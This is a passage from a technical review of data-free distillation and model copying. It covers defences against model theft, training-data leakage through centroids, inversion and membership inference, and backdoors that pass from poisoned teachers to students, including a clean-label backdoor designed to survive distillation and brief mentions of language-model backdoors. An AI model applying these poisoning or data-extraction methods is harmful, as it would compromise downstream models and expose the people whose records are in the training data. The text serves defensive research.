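*Dataset Inference* (2021) looks for signs that a suspected network contains knowledge from the owner's private training images. A copy might retain such signs even if its maker never saw those images, because it learned from a network trained on them. The study treats someone who has the victim's weights and uses data-free distillation as its strongest adversary. It also includes, as a control, a network trained honestly on separate private data. The control is needed because two good classifiers of the same objects will agree on most images,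 so a test could mistake an honest competitor's network for a copy.

All these methods require access to the suspected copy. A thief who sells the copy's answers has to expose it to some extent, but a thief who uses it privately to prepare attacks on the original does not.

### Defences by level of access

The table sorts the defences by what the copier holds. Some entries for hard labels are inferences from how the defence works.

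| Defence | Weights | Soft-label queries | Hard-label queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty Teacher | Weaker students, but useful features remain | Weaker students | Probably little effect |
| Decoy images | Weaker students, less so after filtering | Effective in tests on house numbers | Untested here |
| Rounding or perturbation | None | Small to moderate effect | Almost none |
| MISLEADER | None if the thief has the original teacher | Strong against DFME | Moderate effect |
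| Query limits and detectors | None | Depends on the attack and number of accounts | Depends on the attack and number of accounts |
| Watermarks, fingerprints and dataset inference | Possible if the owner can test the copy | Possible if the owner can test the copy | Possible if the owner can test the copy |

A thief who has copied the weights sends no queries to the owner's service, so query limits, detectors and altered answers cannot affect the thief. Only defences built into the network can interfere with distillation, and these matter mainly when the thief wants a smaller or different network, because the stolen original still works. If a model is installed on customers' phones, an owner who relies on query monitoring therefore also has to keep the weights from being extracted.

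## What else a copy carries: traces of training data and backdoors

Papers on data-free distillation often present it as a way to protect privacy. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025), for example, describes it as compressing models "while retaining privacy protection". The idea is that a student cannot reveal images it never saw. But the teacher learned from those images, and the student learns from the teacher. The claim also combines three separate questions:

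- Does a synthetic image show a real training example, such as one patient's scan?
- Does it show what a class looks like in general?
- Can someone who has the student work out that a particular record was in the teacher's training set?

*Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) likewise separates attacks that reconstruct training samples from attacks that produce a typical member of a class. A typical image of a horse reveals little about any one training photograph. But in a face recogniser each class is one person, so a typical image of the class shows that person.

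A realistic image may not be a real training example. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains that many images fit the same output, so attackers favour natural-looking ones, sometimes using a generator. The generator can add plausible details that no training image contained.

### Are averages safe?

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the centroids in *Dream Distillation* reduce privacy concerns because they are averages, so the owner never releases the activations of a single image. This is reasonable for large clusters but not for very small ones, because k-means may put an unusual record in a cluster of its own, and the centroid is then that record's exact activation vector. In medical data, patients with the rarest conditions might therefore get the least protection.

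The principal components can reveal more. Suppose two patients' scans form a cluster, with pooled vectors of $(6.0, 1.0)$ and $(6.6, 1.8)$. The centroid is $(6.3, 1.4)$. The only component is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a variance of 0.25 and so a standard deviation of 0.5. Anyone with this metadata can recover both patients' vectors:

$$(6.3, 1.4) \pm 0.5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 1.8)\ \text{and}\ (6.0, 1.0).$$

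Larger clusters could reveal which images belong to them. The vectors in a cluster of $n$ images differ from their centroid in at most $n-1$ independent directions. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe about 50 components per cluster, which would cover every direction in a cluster of up to 51 images. Someone with a candidate photograph could run it through the teacher, subtract the centroid from the resulting vector and check whether the difference is a combination of those components. A member of such a cluster would pass, but a new photograph would almost certainly fail, because the vectors have 256 dimensions and the components cover only about 50.

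The average cluster probably had about 50 images, but the clusters may have shared their components, which would make this check much less reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test the privacy of their metadata. An owner could reduce the risk by merging small clusters and storing far fewer components than there are images.

Someone who recovers a vector may still be unable to turn it back into a picture. The best evidence comes from federated learning, in which several participants train a shared network and exchange summaries instead of data. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) describes an attempt to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from each class's average features with two kinds of decoder network. The averages were difficult to invert, partly because they contain so few numbers. In *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical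 Generative Prototypes* (2024), inverting similar summaries produced only shapeless noise. Although *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks* (2022) calls averaging irreversible, it suggests that a participant with very few examples of a class might withhold that class's average.

Averaging does not always keep the underlying images private. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) reconstructed images from the gradients that participants share in federated learning, and found that averaging gradients over several images did not protect them. This does not prove that anyone could reconstruct a picture from a centroid, because a gradient has one number for every weight in the network and so holds far more information than a centroid.

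How much an image's features reveal also depends on how the teacher was trained. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) reports that a single image's feature vector from an adversarially trained network can be used to reconstruct a picture much like the original, whereas vectors from ordinary networks produce noisy patterns.

### Images inverted from three networks

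Frank and Davis trained students on abstract shader images and asked whether such students reveal less about the original classes. They applied DeepInversion to three MobileNetV2 networks for CIFAR-10, tried over 1,000 settings, and chose example images from the setting with the lowest loss.

| Network | What they saw in the inverted images |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Recognisable horse, airplane, truck and bird |
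| Student distilled on real CIFAR-10 images | Recognisable horse, ship, truck and bird, with slightly less detail |
| Student distilled on shader images | Mostly abstract textures, with a vague cat or car in a couple of cases |

Frank and Davis judged the images by eye and gave no measure of similarity. The comparison also covers only what classes look like and does not test whether the images show real training examples.

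Another explanation for the result is that DeepInversion matches a network's batch-norm statistics, and the third network's statistics came from shader images, so its inverted images would look like shaders. The student still recognised CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.86% accuracy, against the teacher's 95.05%, so it had learned a lot about the classes. An attacker who used a generator of natural images instead of the stored statistics might extract more. Frank and Davis call their method completely privacy-preserving for the original data, but this test cannot establish that.

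### Inverted faces

Attacks on face recognisers search a generator's output for a face that the network assigns to a chosen person. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, assigns the face to the same person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) instead used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, to check whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. On pairs of real images, Gemini classified 93.84% of true matches and 4.41% of false ones as the same person.

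| Attack and target | Faces used to train the generator | Success by the usual test | Same person, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on a ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI on a ResNet-18 | MetFaces (faces in artworks) | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI on a VGG-16 | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| PLG-MI on a VGG-16 | CelebA, also the source of the private photographs | 98.73% | 73.73% |

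In 27 experiments, including a few on dog breeds, the rate never reached 80%. The usual test is too easy to pass because an image can contain patterns that several classifiers associate with a person but people do not.

These results lower the estimated risk but do not remove it. An attack is still a serious breach if over a quarter of its reconstructions show the right person. The last two rows also suggest that an attacker does much better with a generator trained on similar faces, so the attacker's own data matters here too.

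### Membership inference on students

Membership inference can succeed even when no image reveals anything. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested it on distilled students with an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many imitation networks, half with a particular record in the teacher's training set and half without it, and checks which half the real student's output resembles more.

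If the private data reaches a student only through its teacher's outputs, the student cannot contain more information about that data than the teacher does. Distillation made the attack less accurate on average, but it gave many records almost no protection. For 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points.

Information about a training image can reach the copy through the teacher's predictions on other images. In one example, researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using only predictions on ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds, but most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher treat them as slightly bird-like. Someone who steals a model through queries could therefore examine the copy for traces of the victim's training data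 without sending more queries.

Those students learned from real images. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) ran a similar test on a data-free student trained with the fast inversion method of Fang, Mo and colleagues. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and put each one in the training sets of half the teachers. A network has to memorise a mislabelled image, so these images stand in for the most vulnerable records. The table gives the share that the attack detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

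| Training method | Accuracy | Members detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the private images | 94.78% | 100% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% |
| Differentially private training, weaker protection | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| Differentially private training, stronger protection | 83.26% | 0.40% |

With about 250 of these images in each teacher's training set, the attack would correctly identify about 108 of them from the data-free student, with about one false alarm for every four students. Ordinary photographs are at less risk, but privacy law and ethics protect unusual people too.

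Neither the look of synthetic images nor a membership test is enough on its own to rule out a leak of training data. Zhao and Zhang found a synthetic image that looked nothing like a particular mislabelled photograph, yet the teacher gave the two almost the same logits, with a correlation of nearly 0.999. Such images can pass on what the teacher memorised. They also found that, in a form of dataset distillation that starts from private photographs, the membership test detected only 1.51% of members even though the synthetic images looked almost exactly like the originals.

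Other results are mixed. *Synthetic Image Learning* (2024) reports that membership inference was ineffective against medical classifiers trained on generated images. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, found that attacks were about as accurate overall against distilled language models as against their teachers, but were better at identifying training examples in the distilled models.

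Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation*, combine it with data-free distillation. In one version, they randomly change some of the teacher's labels for the synthetic images. With $c$ classes and a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, the basic rule keeps the teacher's label with probability

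$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+c-1}.$$

For ten classes and $\varepsilon = 2$, the correct class has a 45% chance and each wrong class has a 6% chance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but noisier labels. The method suits an owner who wants to release a safer student, but it does not restrain a thief, who has no reason to add the noise.

### When a backdoor passes to the student

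The teacher can also pass on a backdoor. This works like a watermark, except that an attacker plants it, for example to make a classifier label any picture with a small grid in the corner as "airplane". Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 teachers with ten triggers and distilled each teacher in four ways in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*.

When the student learned from 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs, none of the ten backdoors transferred. With each of the three data-free methods, between three and eight did, with success rates above 90%. The success rate is the share of images containing the trigger that the student assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The table also shows the effect of the team's defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD.

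| Trigger | Distillation method | Accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy, defended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | Micaelli and Storkey | 82.7% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 22.5% |
| Trojan watermark | Contrastive inversion | 89.1% | 99.0% | 79.8% | 8.0% |
| Trojan watermark | One photograph | 82.3% | 100% | 62.3% | 21.8% |
| Corner grid | Micaelli and Storkey | 71.9% | 96.9% | 68.3% | 0.7% |
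| Corner grid | One photograph | 79.8% | 99.6% | 78.2% | 14.5% |
| Corner square | Contrastive inversion | 88.3% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 6.0% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that a generator that searches for images on which student and teacher disagree can drift towards the trigger, much as it does towards decoy images, and that the student then learns the backdoor from those images.

That cannot explain the photograph method, because the teacher isn't used to make those images. The backdoor seems to reach the copy through the teacher's soft labels instead. Some heavily altered crops may by chance resemble the trigger, especially the Trojan watermark, which looks rather like random noise.

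Triggers spread across the whole image mostly failed to transfer. Transfer also depended on the teacher's size. With Micaelli and Storkey's method, the corner grid's success rate was 96.9% for a 16-layer teacher and 4.6% for a 40-layer one.

### How the Anti-Backdoor defence works

The defence has two parts. During distillation, it tests for suspicious images by shuffling the channels in the teacher's last few layers. Shuffling usually changes the prediction for an ordinary image, which activates many channels, but often doesn't for an image with a trigger, which relies on a few strong ones. The method discourages the generator from making images whose predicted class stays the same after shuffling, or gives such images less weight if they come from a fixed collection.

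Late in training, the defence searches for one small pattern that changes the student's outputs on most images, then trains the student to ignore it. In tests with the Trojan watermark and Micaelli and Storkey's method, shuffling alone reduced the attack's success rate to 57.0%, the search alone to 44.1%, and both together to 22.5%.

The defence lowers accuracy by anywhere from under 2 points to 20, and a backdoor that still works a fifth of the time is dangerous. Hong and colleagues also point out that the defence could remove an owner's watermark.

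### Backdoors designed to survive copying

Distilling with clean photographs stopped all ten of those backdoors, but *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that survives it. The attacker finds a pattern that is already common in ordinary images, such as a certain 4 by 4 patch of pixels in the bottom-right corner, then relabels the 5% of training images that come closest to it, without altering any pixels. The clean photographs used for distillation also contain the pattern, so the student learns the teacher's response to it. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor by pasting the patch into an image.

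On ImageNet, an ordinary corner trigger worked on 99.11% of images with the teacher, but on only 0.11% with a student distilled on clean photographs. The new backdoor worked on 99.95% with the teacher and 96.23% with the student. It also worked on 94.76% with a student distilled on synthetic OpenGL images, although that student was only 15.48% accurate. It failed completely when the distillation photographs came from a subset without the attacker's target class, so whether the backdoor transfers still depends on the images used for distillation.

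Research on language models shows a similar pattern. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors mostly did not survive distillation, but new ones survived when the attacker could anticipate what kind of text the student would learn from. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes an attack in which rare trigger words appear in a tiny share of the distillation prompts.

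A copy of an untrusted model may therefore contain the model's backdoors. High accuracy on ordinary images does not rule this out, since the poisoned CIFAR-10 teachers scored between 90% and 94%. Copying with clean, relevant photographs is safer against ordinary triggers than copying with synthetic images, but people who have to rely on data-free distillation usually lack such photographs. They can use the Anti-Backdoor defence instead, with some loss of accuracy.

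Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed that poisoned distillation images can give a student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. Anyone who copies a model using synthetic images downloaded from someone else therefore has to trust the maker of the images as well as the maker of the model.
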